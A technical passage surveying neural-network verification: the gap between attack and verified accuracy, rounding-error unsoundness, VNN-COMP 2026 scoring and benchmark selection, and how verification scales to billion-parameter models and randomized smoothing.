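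These measurements exist only for networks where a complete verifier can resolve all or nearly all images, and such networks may not be typical. Hidden counterexamples could be rare or common in networks where most images remain unresolved.

SoundnessBench shows that a network can withstand AutoAttack, and an attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, at inputs where it isn't robust. This matters most when the person who trained the network has a reason to make it look robust. Tjeng and colleagues suggested that someone could make a network look robust by placing counterexamples near the edge of the allowed set, and Zhou and colleagues have done so on small networks. It is unknown whether the method would work for thousands of images on a large network.

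The objection does not undermine the benchmark's main use, which is finding bugs in verifiers. A single false proof shows that a verifier has a bug, however unusual the network.

### Proofs and rounding errors

Even without ordinary bugs, a verifier's guarantee can fail in practice because of rounding errors, as Jia and Rinard noted for exact verifiers.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, used rounding errors to find counterexamples inside certified ℓ2 radii. Their attack moves an input towards the decision boundary until it reaches the edge of the certified region, then tries many nearby floating-point values. On an unmodified MNIST network certified with β-CROWN's method, the attack succeeded for up to 15% of images when they computed the perturbation's ℓ2 norm with ordinary floating-point arithmetic. When they used an upper bound on the true norm instead,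 success rates were lower but above zero.

Jin and colleagues attacked each image at the limit of its own certified radius, whereas verified accuracy normally uses one radius for all images. Rounding errors of this kind affect verified accuracy only for images whose limit is extremely close to that shared radius, so the result does not mean that 15% of a published verified accuracy is false.

Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is unreliable because the error depends on the network and the data. Jin and colleagues instead propose interval arithmetic that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

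This protects statements about the exact network, but the deployed program may still behave differently. Evaluated from left to right in double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, and some change the order from one run to the next. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that bounds on the exact output need not cover the deployed program's output. Every verifier they tested failed on networks designed to exploit the difference.

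Attack accuracy is usually measured by running the program that implements the network, while verified accuracy describes the network in exact arithmetic. The ordering V ≤ R ≤ A is therefore guaranteed only if the proof also covers the rounding and order of operations in the program under attack.

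## Time limits and test selection in the verifier competition

VNN-COMP, the annual verifier competition, ranks verifiers by the problems they solve, not by attack and verified accuracy. Each problem combines a network, a property to check (often robustness around one image) and a time limit. A tool solves the problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The problems it leaves unsolved correspond to the unresolved inputs in a gap. How many there are depends on the verifier, but also on the time limits and on which problems the benchmark designers chose.

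### The 2026 rules

The designer of each benchmark sets its time limits, which may total at most six hours, so the time per problem depends mainly on the number of problems. The CIFAR-100 benchmark has 200 problems with 100 seconds each, while a benchmark for VGG-16, a large photograph classifier, has 18 problems with 1,200 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues list two of the 24 main-track benchmarks at 11.5 and 15 hours, which exceeds the six-hour limit. Entrants choose one of three rented machines of equal cost, two with a GPU and one with more processor cores but no GPU.

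A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer costs 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. If a tool's reported proofs are right with probability q, reporting them pays on average when

10q > 150(1 − q),

which means q above 93.75%. This assumes that somebody notices the errors. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they treat a reported proof as wrong only if a tool produces a valid counterexample. If nobody finds one, a false proof earns 10 points.

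The penalty can outweigh many correct answers. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, the verifier NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 problems but received 86 penalties. Its total was −3,270 points, which counts as zero.

For each benchmark, the organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool gets 100. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN got 100 for solving 160 of 200 problems, and it would have got the same score for solving 60 if every other tool had solved fewer. The scores therefore rank tools within one year but cannot measure progress between years.

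The organisers of the 2026 competition also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that violated the problem's constraints by up to a small tolerance, to allow for rounding. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem. For example, a tolerance of 0.0001 per pixel would enlarge a radius of 1/255 by about 2.5%. If a network were robust at the stated radius but not at the enlarged one, a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct.

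Under the new rule, the altered input must satisfy the constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output also meets the conditions exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that reported a proof gets a penalty. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its 10 points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that reported a proof, so opposite answers can both earn points. Fixing the software version makes the check repeatable, but it doesn't show what the network would output in exact arithmetic.

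### How selection widens the gap

The α,β-CROWN team designed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track, including the ones for vision transformers and CIFAR-100. The team filtered the vision-transformer images using a PGD attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and a simple bound similar to CROWN. For CIFAR-100, the team removed only the images that plain CROWN could verify, so the 18% with counterexamples remain.

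To see the effect on the gap, suppose that a network classifies 1,000 images correctly. PGD finds adversarial examples for 40 of them, and a simple bound proves 760 robust. A strong verifier proves the same 760 robust and another 120 of the remaining 200, which leaves 80 unresolved.

| Test set | Images | Attack accuracy | Gap with the simple bound | Gap with the strong verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
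| All images | 1,000 | 96% | 20 points | 8 points |
| Easy proofs removed | 240 | 83.3% | 83.3 points | 33.3 points |
| Easy proofs and broken images removed | 200 | 100% | 100 points | 40 points |

The strong verifier leaves the same 80 images unresolved in every row. If the designers remove easily proved images that make up a share e of the original test set and broken images that make up a share c, the verifier's gap grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e − c), which is 5 in the last row.

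In the 2026 results, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 vision-transformer problems, so the gap is 38.5 points. On CIFAR-100, it proved 127 and found counterexamples for 33, which leaves a gap of 20 points. Both gaps were measured on selected images and would probably be much smaller on full test sets.

Konstantin Kaulen chose the problems for the Challenging Certified Training benchmark by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them. Three of the ten problems for each network had timed out after 1,000 seconds. Such problems make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the full test sets. The order of the published results suggests which 18 problems these are. If that reading is right, tools in the competition found counterexamples for three of the 18 and proved none robust. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, found two of the three in about 10 and 31 seconds. At least some timeouts on these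 networks therefore come from images that are not robust, and a better attack could have resolved them.

The test selection that made Marabou's error hard to notice in 2023 also leaves a new result in doubt. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, taking 0.8 to 1.5 seconds on each. α,β-CROWN needed more than a minute for some of those it proved. On CIFAR-100, ACT was much weaker than α,β-CROWN, with 35 proofs against 127. Nobody has shown that ACT's vision-transformer proofs are wrong, and if they are valid, every image in α,β-CROWN's 38.5-point gap is robust. Either way, ACT's result lowered α,β-CROWN's score on the vision-transformer benchmark from 100 to 61.5.

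### Equivalent networks that are harder to verify

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built the ReluSplitter benchmark because many older problems had become too easy or too hard to distinguish between modern verifiers. Their program takes a network and a property and makes stable neurons unstable, producing an equivalent network on which the property is harder to verify.

A small example shows how this can happen. Take the margin

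m(x) = 0.03 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 1)

for x between −ε and ε, with ε below 1. Both neurons are always on, so a linear relaxation treats them exactly and proves the true margin of 0.03. Over this range, the first neuron's output also equals

1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

If we substitute this expression, the margin becomes

m(x) = 0.03 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x,

which is still 0.03 for every allowed x. But the network now has two unstable neurons, and the best linear bound falls to 0.03 − ε/2. At ε = 0.1, the relaxation proved robustness for the first network and fails on the second. For a test set of such inputs, the gap would rise from zero to 100 points without any change in robust accuracy. A verifier that splits at x = 0 would close it again.

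The competition benchmark contains 120 problems, some with original networks and some with rewritten ones. Problems with rewritten networks have three times the usual time limit. Both α,β-CROWN and a new tool called Vibecheck solved all 120, proving 96 and finding counterexamples for the other 24, so the correct answers are known. NeuralSAT, from the group that designed the benchmark, left 12 unsolved.

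SuperSimple found all 24 counterexamples but only 28 proofs. Its gap of 57 points consists of 68 properties that hold but that it could not prove. The published totals combine original and rewritten networks, so they do not show how much of this gap comes from the rewriting.

### Comparison with a simple baseline

Kaulen wrote SuperSimple to find out how much of the competition a basic method could solve. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, without branch and bound, and returns "unknown" if none of them succeeds.

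In the main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 1,182. The difference in proofs was much larger, with 544 for SuperSimple and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. However, SuperSimple has results for only 16 of the 24 benchmarks, so the table also compares the two tools on just those 16. The last rows cover three benchmarks that test the robustness of image classifiers: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and Challenging Certified Training.

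| Benchmarks | Answer | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole main track | Counterexamples | 1,007 | 1,182 |
| | Proofs | 544 | 1,982 |
| 16 with SuperSimple results | Counterexamples | 1,007 | 1,087 |
| | Proofs | 544 | 1,607 |
| Three image benchmarks | Counterexamples | 79 | 82 |
| | Proofs | 0 | 293 |

On the 16 shared benchmarks, SuperSimple found 93% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 34% as many proofs. It found 80 fewer counterexamples, and two artificial benchmarks account for 61 of that difference: SoundnessBench, which contains hidden counterexamples, and SAT ReLU, which encodes logic puzzles as networks. Excluding the sentence-classifier benchmark, where each tool found 662 counterexamples, lowers SuperSimple's share of counterexamples to 81% but hardly changes its share of proofs.

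On these problems, then, a strong verifier does better mainly because it completes more proofs, although both tools use gradient-based attacks to look for counterexamples and may miss the same ones.

SuperSimple proved nothing on the image benchmarks, which also makes simple bounds look weaker than they are. The designers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, and SuperSimple ran on the machine without a GPU, where α-CROWN may have run out of time. On a malware classifier benchmark that wasn't filtered this way, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 problems. Kaulen suggests that a benchmark is of little use for measuring further progress when a tool this simple solves almost all of it.

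### Second place for an AI-written verifier

Vibecheck came second in the main track with 2,278.6 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344.0. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Their group's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh.

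Vibecheck combines several published techniques, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and slopes tuned as in α-CROWN. The only part Wehbe and Bak call "maybe new" is its GPU solver for branch and bound. Vibecheck's result is therefore better evidence that AI tools have made strong verifiers quicker to build than that the underlying methods have improved. This could still narrow the gap, because researchers who use weak verifiers for lack of engineering time could now report higher verified accuracies on the same networks.

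Familiar benchmarks probably helped Vibecheck. König (2025) points out in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* that competitors see the benchmarks beforehand and adapt their tools and settings to them, while most users run a verifier with its default settings. In 2026, 15 of the 24 benchmarks in the main track had a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names. Still, Vibecheck also did well on Challenging Certified Training, a new benchmark, where it solved 33 problems, compared with 38 for α,β-CROWN and 20 for NeuralSAT.

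König's own experiments used default settings and more networks than a typical comparison, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. On 2,500 MNIST problems with ReLU networks at radius 0.012, at least one of three GPU verifiers solved 2,308, but all three solved only 948 of them. Because the verifiers were partly complementary, a ranking by total score can mislead, and the gap measured with any one of them can overstate how many problems are beyond current methods.

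### What ten times more time buys

Ladner and colleagues publish the running time for every solved problem, so we can count how many a tool would have solved under a shorter limit. The table shows these counts as running totals for Vibecheck on half of the CIFAR-100 benchmark (problems 100 to 199) and on all 200 vision-transformer problems.

| Time per problem | CIFAR-100, counterexamples | CIFAR-100, proofs | Vision transformers, proofs |
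|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 18 | 0 | 34 |
| 20 s | 18 | 9 | 58 |
| 30 s | 18 | 41 | 80 |
| 50 s | 18 | 61 | 102 |
| 100 s | 18 | 62 | 111 |

Raising the time limit from 10 to 100 seconds increases the number of solved CIFAR-100 problems from 18 to 80, and all 62 additional answers are proofs. Vibecheck found all its counterexamples within four seconds. If A counts the images for which Vibecheck found no counterexample, A is the same at every time limit in the table, while the gap shrinks from 82 points to 20.

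Most of this improvement comes between 20 and 50 seconds. Raising the limit from 50 to 100 seconds adds only one proof on CIFAR-100 and nine on the vision transformers. Extrapolating the improvement between 10 and 50 seconds to 100 seconds would therefore predict far too many proofs.

The jump is even sharper on the VGG-16 benchmark. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 properties within 27 seconds each, then needed between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds for each of the other three. Raising the time limit from 27 to 270 seconds would therefore have added no proofs, and the last three needed a limit about forty times as long as the first 15 did. The properties cover changes to anywhere from one pixel value to all 150,528, so they probably vary greatly in difficulty.

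The jumps may also reflect how tools divide their time. On the first hundred vision-transformer problems, Vibecheck found 45 proofs within 15 seconds, none in the next 38 seconds, and then seven between 53 and 58 seconds. This pattern suggests the tool switches to another method after a fixed time. Under a different time limit, its developers might have set the switch earlier or later.

The tool's developers also had little reason to make it answer quickly. In their report on the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues explain that the organisers had stopped awarding extra points for speed, and the 2026 rules kept this change. The counts at 10 or 20 seconds come from runs with a 100-second limit, so the tool might have done better at those times if its developers had prepared it for a shorter limit.

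A shorter limit could also change the order of the tools. On many CIFAR-100 images, α,β-CROWN took about 19 seconds to find a proof, while PyRAT, the third-place verifier, took five to nine. With the 100-second limit, α,β-CROWN verified 127 images and PyRAT verified 88, but a 10-second limit would have removed many of α,β-CROWN's proofs and kept PyRAT's.

### The same benchmarks from year to year

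Progress over time cannot be judged from total scores, partly because the competition keeps growing. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, list 12 benchmarks in the main track. There were 16 in 2025 and 24 in 2026, which raised the highest possible total from 1,600 to 2,400 points. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions include benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

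CIFAR-100 is one of the better candidates among the existing benchmarks. Its designers cut it from four networks to two for 2024, and entrants ran it again in 2025 and 2026. Published results for the α,β-CROWN family on these 200 problems include runs from two research papers as well as the latest competition:

| Verifier and setting | Proofs |
|---|---|
| β-CROWN, rerun for the BICCOS paper | 119 |
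| BICCOS, in its own paper | 125 |
| Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS, in its own paper | 131 |
| α,β-CROWN, 2026 competition | 127 |

Only the first two results come from the same experiments, so the later changes are harder to interpret. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN had 100 seconds per problem and ran on an A10G GPU, which is much slower than the H100 that the BICCOS developers used. The fall from 131 to 127 therefore does not mean that the verifier got worse.

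The images may also have changed. Kaulen and colleagues report that entrants in 2025 fixed their settings before the organisers published the final test sets, which suggests that the organisers can draw new images each year. With 200 random images and a proof rate of about 64%, the difference in the number of proofs between two draws would have a standard deviation of about ten. None of the differences between the last three rows would then be distinguishable from chance.

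The competition offered the same choice of machines in 2025 and 2026, but PyRAT's developers switched from the one without a GPU to one with a GPU. Any improvement in its results between those years therefore combines the effects of better software and different hardware.

The vision-transformer benchmark shows a much clearer improvement. α,β-CROWN proved 79 of 200 problems in 2023 and 123 in 2026, which narrowed its gap from 60.5 to 38.5 points. An increase of 44 problems is far too large to come from a new sample of images. Faster hardware or different settings could account for part of it, but a change in attack accuracy could not, since attack accuracy is about 100% by design.

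On other benchmarks, the gap can no longer shrink, however much verifiers improve. ACAS Xu consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. When researchers first checked its ten properties, the proofs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 problems, so the gap is zero for all three tools.

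## Extrapolating to billion-parameter models

Most networks in the earlier sections have fewer than ten million parameters, while many current AI models have billions. A few researchers have run verifiers on much larger networks, and their results show that parameter count alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. Plotting the gap against network size and extending the line to a billion parameters would therefore give an unreliable estimate.

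### Memory for a billion weights

Bound propagation normally has to hold the whole network and the matrices computed from it in one GPU's memory. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) modifies α,β-CROWN to split this load across several GPUs, but tests it on only two.

The paper's largest network has 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, for about 1.07 billion weights. When CROWN was run on it at ℓ∞ radius 0.01, dividing both the weights and CROWN's matrices across GPUs cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 GB per GPU. The paper reports only memory use for this network, so the experiment shows that CROWN can run at this size but not that its bounds can prove anything. The network also has only one hidden layer, so it avoids the looseness that builds up in the bounds from layer to layer.

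Dividing the work this way loosens the bounds in deeper networks, because the program uses interval bounds for some neurons to limit communication between GPUs. On digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer, the lower bounds almost exactly matched those of ordinary CROWN with two layers, but differed by 5.6 with four layers and by 792 with six.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin also tried dividing only the stored weights and reassembling each layer's matrix just before use. This gives exactly the same bounds as a single GPU, and it cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide, fully connected networks. More GPUs would help less and less, because each one still holds CROWN's matrices in full. For d layers, P GPUs and C CROWN matrices in memory at once, they estimate the peak, in units of one weight matrix, as

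d/P + 1 + C,

compared with d + C on a single GPU. With d = 8 and C = 4, that is 12 units on one GPU, 9 on two, 6 on eight, and never less than 5.

Even this saving disappears in branch and bound, where the tuned slopes take far more memory than the weights. For the six-layer digit classifier, the weights take 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report proving only one property with divided weights, for a CIFAR-100 residual network. The proof took 4.64 GB on each of two GPUs, compared with 4.61 GB on one GPU with undivided weights.

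More memory therefore lets a verifier run on a larger network but does not tighten its bounds. Dathathri and colleagues similarly wrote in 2020 that their solver could in principle run on arbitrarily large networks, but that meaningful guarantees for such networks would need further innovations.

### Large networks with easy problems

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. Yet it left unsolved 77 of the 200 problems for the competition's two vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The transformer problems are harder partly because the people who designed them removed the easy ones.

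Another reason is that some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, as Ladner and colleagues note. Each first-layer neuron in VGG-16 takes its input from a 3 × 3 patch of pixels, and the layer has 64 filters. Changing one pixel can therefore affect at most 9 × 64 = 576 of about 3.2 million first-layer neurons, and the rest stay constant. The affected area grows in later layers, but the problem is still far smaller than the parameter count suggests. The 18 properties also differ in how much of the image may change, so solving them all does not give a verified accuracy at any one radius.

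The competition also includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. A verifier can halve the range of each input ten times and check each of the resulting 2²⁰ boxes, about a million. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, halving each range once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

Claims of verification at scale can also rest on very few problems. *Veriphi* (2026) reports running a verifier on a 105.8-million-parameter network that plans cargo for Airbus transport flights. At a radius of 0.05, the verifier verified 4 of 10 problems, averaging 2.6 seconds per problem. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

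Verifiers can handle much larger models when they do not have to cover a set of altered inputs. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computed guaranteed bounds on the probability that a language model's response to one fixed prompt has some property, such as leaking no private data, for models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. It runs the model as usual and explores the most likely responses first. The difference between its upper and lower bounds is the total probability of the responses it has not yet resolved. BEAVER avoids loose layer bounds because it never relaxes a neuron, but its result for a prompt does not cover small changes to that prompt.

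### Transformers from 1,200 to 355 million parameters

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) applies one verifier to five small transformers at the same radius, 0.01. The perturbation changes the numbers that represent each word, not the words themselves. The table shows the time per input and the width of the computed output range, where smaller is better.

| Parameters | Width of output range | Time (s) |
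|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 4,500 | 12.8 | 0.7 |
| 17,000 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| 67,000 | 105.9 | 1.8 |
| 265,000 | 233 | 54 |

Hiding the last row gives a simple test of extrapolation. A power law fitted to the rows for 1,200 and 67,000 parameters predicts a width of about 410 and a time of 3 seconds for the largest model. The actual width was little more than half the prediction, and the time was 18 times as long. These errors arose when extrapolating to a network only four times larger, and a billion parameters is nearly 3,800 times as many as the largest model's 265,000.

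An extrapolation this long also depends heavily on which rows are fitted. For a billion parameters, a power law through the last two rows predicts a width of about 26,000, while one through the third and fifth predicts 3.4 million. The data are also noisy, because the largest model's results come from ten inputs and the other models' results come from three.

The width for the largest model barely changed, from 233.1 to 234.3, when Zhang and colleagues raised the radius from 0.01 to 0.10. Transformers repeatedly rescale their internal values, which limits how large those values can get whatever the input. Zhang and colleagues prove that this also limits the width of their bounds, regardless of the radius. The bounds for this model have probably reached that limit, in which case their width no longer measures how much looseness the verifier has accumulated.

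They also tested GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, by checking whether its most likely next token (a word or part of a word) could change. They used 50 texts at each radius:

| Radius | Withstood the attack | Certified | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 100% | 98% | 2 |
| 0.001 | 96% | 92% | 4 |
| 0.002 | 90% | 40% | 50 |

Doubling the radius from 0.001 to 0.002 widened the gap from 4 to 50 points on the same network. Zhang and colleagues estimate that these radii are only about 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token.

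The certificates are not strict proofs. To rule out the 50,237 less likely tokens, the method measures how far 20 random perturbations move the model's final internal values, then multiplies the result by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified two cases that an attack could break. Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2, which removed the known errors but lowered the certified share at radius 0.002 from 54% to 40%, widening the gap by 14 points.

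The test on a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 checked only which token a part of the model's second layer gives the most weight. It took about 2,700 seconds per text, compared with 22 on the smaller version. The gap between attack-tested and verified robustness was 50 points, compared with 30, even though the radius was half as large. However, the method also kept a smaller share of the information about how the input affects that layer, so model size may not explain the whole difference.

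### When verified accuracy reaches zero

The gap is A − V, and V cannot be negative, so the gap cannot exceed A, the attack accuracy. Once a verifier cannot prove any input robust, the gap equals A, and looser bounds cannot widen it.

For example, suppose that 80% of test images are robust, that the attack breaks all the others, and that the smallest margins of the robust images are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the verifier's bound is always lower than the true minimum by an amount s. The verifier then proves an image robust only if its smallest margin is above s, which gives V = 80% × (1 − s) for s up to 1, and zero after that. If s doubles with every tenfold increase in size, the results are:

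| Parameters | Shortfall s | Verified accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 72% | 8 |
| 1 million | 0.2 | 64% | 16 |
| 10 million | 0.4 | 48% | 32 |
| 100 million | 0.8 | 16% | 64 |
| 1 billion | 1.6 | 0% | 80 |
| 10 billion | 3.2 | 0% | 80 |

The gap doubles in each of the first four rows, so extending the trend to a billion parameters would predict an impossible gap of 128 points. The bounds become twice as loose between the last two rows, although those rows alone might suggest that size had stopped mattering. A new verifier that halved the shortfall for the largest network would be an improvement, but the gap would stay at 80 points.

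This has already happened on much smaller networks. α-CROWN verified nothing on either ConvSmall or ConvLarge for MNIST, so its gap equaled the attack accuracy.

### The exponential worst case

A common argument against verifying large networks is that k unstable neurons can require checking 2^k cases in the worst case. For a million unstable neurons, that number has about 300,000 digits. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou and colleagues point out that this worst case applies to any exact verifier that splits ReLUs. Li and colleagues list a running time exponential in depth times width for every complete verifier in their survey.

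But this is the worst case, and real searches are usually far smaller. Tjeng and colleagues verified two MNIST networks with identical architectures, one of which had 425 more unstable ReLUs on average. Its worst case is 2⁴²⁵ (about 10¹²⁸) times as large, but verification took only 39 times as long. They found that the number of unstable ReLUs and the number of rival classes the solver could not rule out in advance predicted solving time better than the total number of ReLUs did.

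With good bounds, the verifier can settle most cases without splitting them further. β-CROWN averages 63,800 cases on CNN-A-Adv, about as many as 16 neurons would produce if every combination needed checking. A better rule for choosing which part of the problem to split can also reduce the number of cases, as it did by a factor of ten in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019).

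Averages over solved problems exclude searches that timed out, so they underestimate the typical running time, while the worst case greatly overestimates it. Neither gives a usable estimate for a billion-parameter network, because running time depends on how many neurons stay unstable and how many of those the bounds can handle without splitting.

### What a forecast would have to hold fixed

A trend across network sizes supports a forecast only if nothing but size changes. The verifier and its settings, the hardware, the time limit, the attack, the test images, the norm and the radius have to stay the same. Training is harder to hold fixed, because the same method can produce a different balance between accuracy and verifiability at each size. In the competition's certified CIFAR-10 networks, the wider version had a much larger gap than the narrower one at one radius and almost the same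 gap at another.

*Fast BATLLNN* (2021) shows how easily something other than network size can change in a scaling experiment. It tests a verifier for a special type of network on twenty problems at each of several sizes. Timeouts increased with network size, except at the largest size. The program that generated the problems needed too much memory there, so the researchers reused output limits from networks half as large, which they suspect explains the exception.

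A forecast also needs data from network sizes where verified accuracy is well above zero, and a test on a larger network that wasn't used to fit it. Nobody appears to have published a forecast of the gap or verification time for billion-parameter models that meets these conditions.

The best case for predictable scaling comes from networks built to be certified. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses weight matrices that preserve the length of every vector, so the product of the layers' norms is 1 at any depth. If each of 32 layers could stretch its input by a factor of 1.5, the product would be about 430,000. Certifying an input takes a single run of the network. On ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 1, verified accuracy was 21.1% with one billion parameters and 22.4% with two billion.

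Hu and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack, but it cannot exceed accuracy on unaltered images, which was 40.2% for the smaller network and 41.0% for the larger. The gap is therefore at most 19.1 points for the smaller network and 18.6 for the larger. Verification with a modest gap is already possible at a billion parameters, but for a specialised architecture with low accuracy on unaltered images.

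They also trained a series of networks on 400 of the ImageNet classes, with roughly twice as many parameters at each step:

| Width, with 32 layers | Verified accuracy | Layers, with width 2,048 | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 22.9% | 8 | 22.4% |
| 1,456 | 24.5% | 16 | 24.7% |
| 2,048 | 26.2% | 32 | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 28.2% | 64 | 26.9% |
| 4,096 | 30.0% | 128 | 26.8% |

Continuing the average gain over the first three widths predicts a verified accuracy of 29.5% for the widest network, half a point below the actual result. The same method predicts 30.0% for the deepest network, 3.2 points too high, though the error may be smaller because the paper elsewhere reports 28.9% for a network with the same depth and width. Even in this carefully designed series, a forecast based on parameter count would have to specify whether the extra parameters add width or depth.

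Whether verified accuracy rises or falls as a network grows can also depend on the radius. On CIFAR-10, when Hu and colleagues doubled the width of their network, verified accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.2% at ℓ2 radius 36/255 but fell from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. They attribute the drop to overfitting to a small dataset.

For attacks, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) does fit a formula across many image models:

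attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

This formula gives about 21% at a billion parameters and falls below zero at about 35 billion, so it cannot hold for arbitrarily large models. It averages over random noise, masks and common image corruptions, which are much weaker than a search for the worst allowed change. It therefore cannot be used to predict attack accuracy when forecasting the gap.

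Forecasting works better within a single problem than from small networks to large ones, because the samples come from the problem being solved. *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier for changes to a few pixels, tests a sample of subproblems and uses the results to plan the rest of its search. Saturation affects these estimates too. If the verifier proves every sampled subproblem of some size, the estimated success rate is 100%, implying that subproblems of that size never need splitting. FocusBranch adjusts its estimates to avoid this.

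### Measures that still vary at zero verified accuracy

For each image, one can divide the largest radius the verifier can prove by the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds. This ratio can be well above zero even when the verifier proves nothing at the radius used in a published table. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, it stayed almost constant across the three MNIST networks on which CROWN's gap rose steeply. The ratio requires more computation because both tools must search over many radii, and a weak attack makes the verifier look worse than it is.

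Margins allow a similar comparison at a fixed radius. The difference between the lowest margin the attack finds and the verifier's lower bound keeps growing as the bounds loosen. In the example above, it would equal s if the attack found the true minimum. Computing it takes only one run of each tool per image. However, multiplying all of a network's scores by ten multiplies this difference by ten without changing any answer, so it should be divided by the margin on the unaltered image before comparing networks. The transformer series also shows that the bounds themselves can reach a limit.

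Solving time separates easy problems from hard ones even when a verifier solves them all, but a timeout gives only a lower bound on the time needed. *Fast BATLLNN* leaves timeouts out of its plotted times, which makes the larger networks look easier than they were. Plotting the number of problems solved against time avoids this, though the results still depend on the hardware.

Unstable neurons are easy to count on a network of any size if the verifier can compute bounds for it, even if the verifier proves nothing. Their number also directly affects the search. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) added a step to the verifier NeuralSAT that tries to show that more neurons are always on or always off. With this step, NeuralSAT solved more problems in a benchmark of 51 difficult MNIST problems, and the time for one problem fell from just over 300 seconds to just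 over 200.

The number of unstable ReLUs does not reliably rank networks by how hard they are to verify. In experiments by Tjeng and colleagues, the network trained on a semidefinite bound had just over half as many unstable ReLUs as the adversarially trained convolutional network, but the verifier timed out on it more than five times as often. Some neurons affect the margin much more than others, but the count weights them all equally.

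The ratio of radii is probably the best of these measures for studying size, because it has the same meaning for every network and does not depend on the scale of the scores. All of the measures still require holding training and the other conditions fixed.

### Why randomized smoothing is not comparable

Randomized smoothing already provides certificates for large ImageNet classifiers. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier f on each, and returns the class with the most votes. *Lipschitz Thinking* explains that this majority vote is a new classifier, g, and that the certificate applies to g.

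Suppose that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and that f returns the winning class with probability at least p, where p is above ½. No change with an ℓ2 length below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the answer of g, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is about 1.16.

The method never computes bounds inside f, so f's layers and unstable neurons do not matter. Li and colleagues give the running time as the number of samples multiplied by the time to run the network once. Hu and colleagues report that each image takes thousands to tens of thousands of samples, and that most tests therefore use at most 1,000 images.

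The samples give only an estimate of p, so the certificate can be wrong. Researchers usually keep the probability of this below 0.1%. If the classifier assigns all of 1,000 noisy copies to the same class, the lower bound on p at that error level is 0.9931, and the certified radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the radius rises to 1.91. More sampling can therefore increase the certified radius without any change to the classifier.

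A small example shows why the certificate provides little information about f. Suppose f has a single input and gives the right answer everywhere except between 0.005 and 0.006. Then f has a counterexample within 0.01 of the input 0. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, a noisy copy of that input lands in the bad interval only about 0.16% of the time, so the vote is almost always correct. With enough samples, g gets a certified radius of about 0.74.

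For a test set of such inputs at radius 0.01, the attack accuracy of f is zero and the verified accuracy of g is 100%. Subtracting the second from the first gives a gap of −100 points, which is meaningless because the two numbers describe different classifiers. Measuring the gap for g would require attacking g itself, averaging over many noisy copies of the input at each step. Even then, V ≤ R ≤ A would hold only with high probability.
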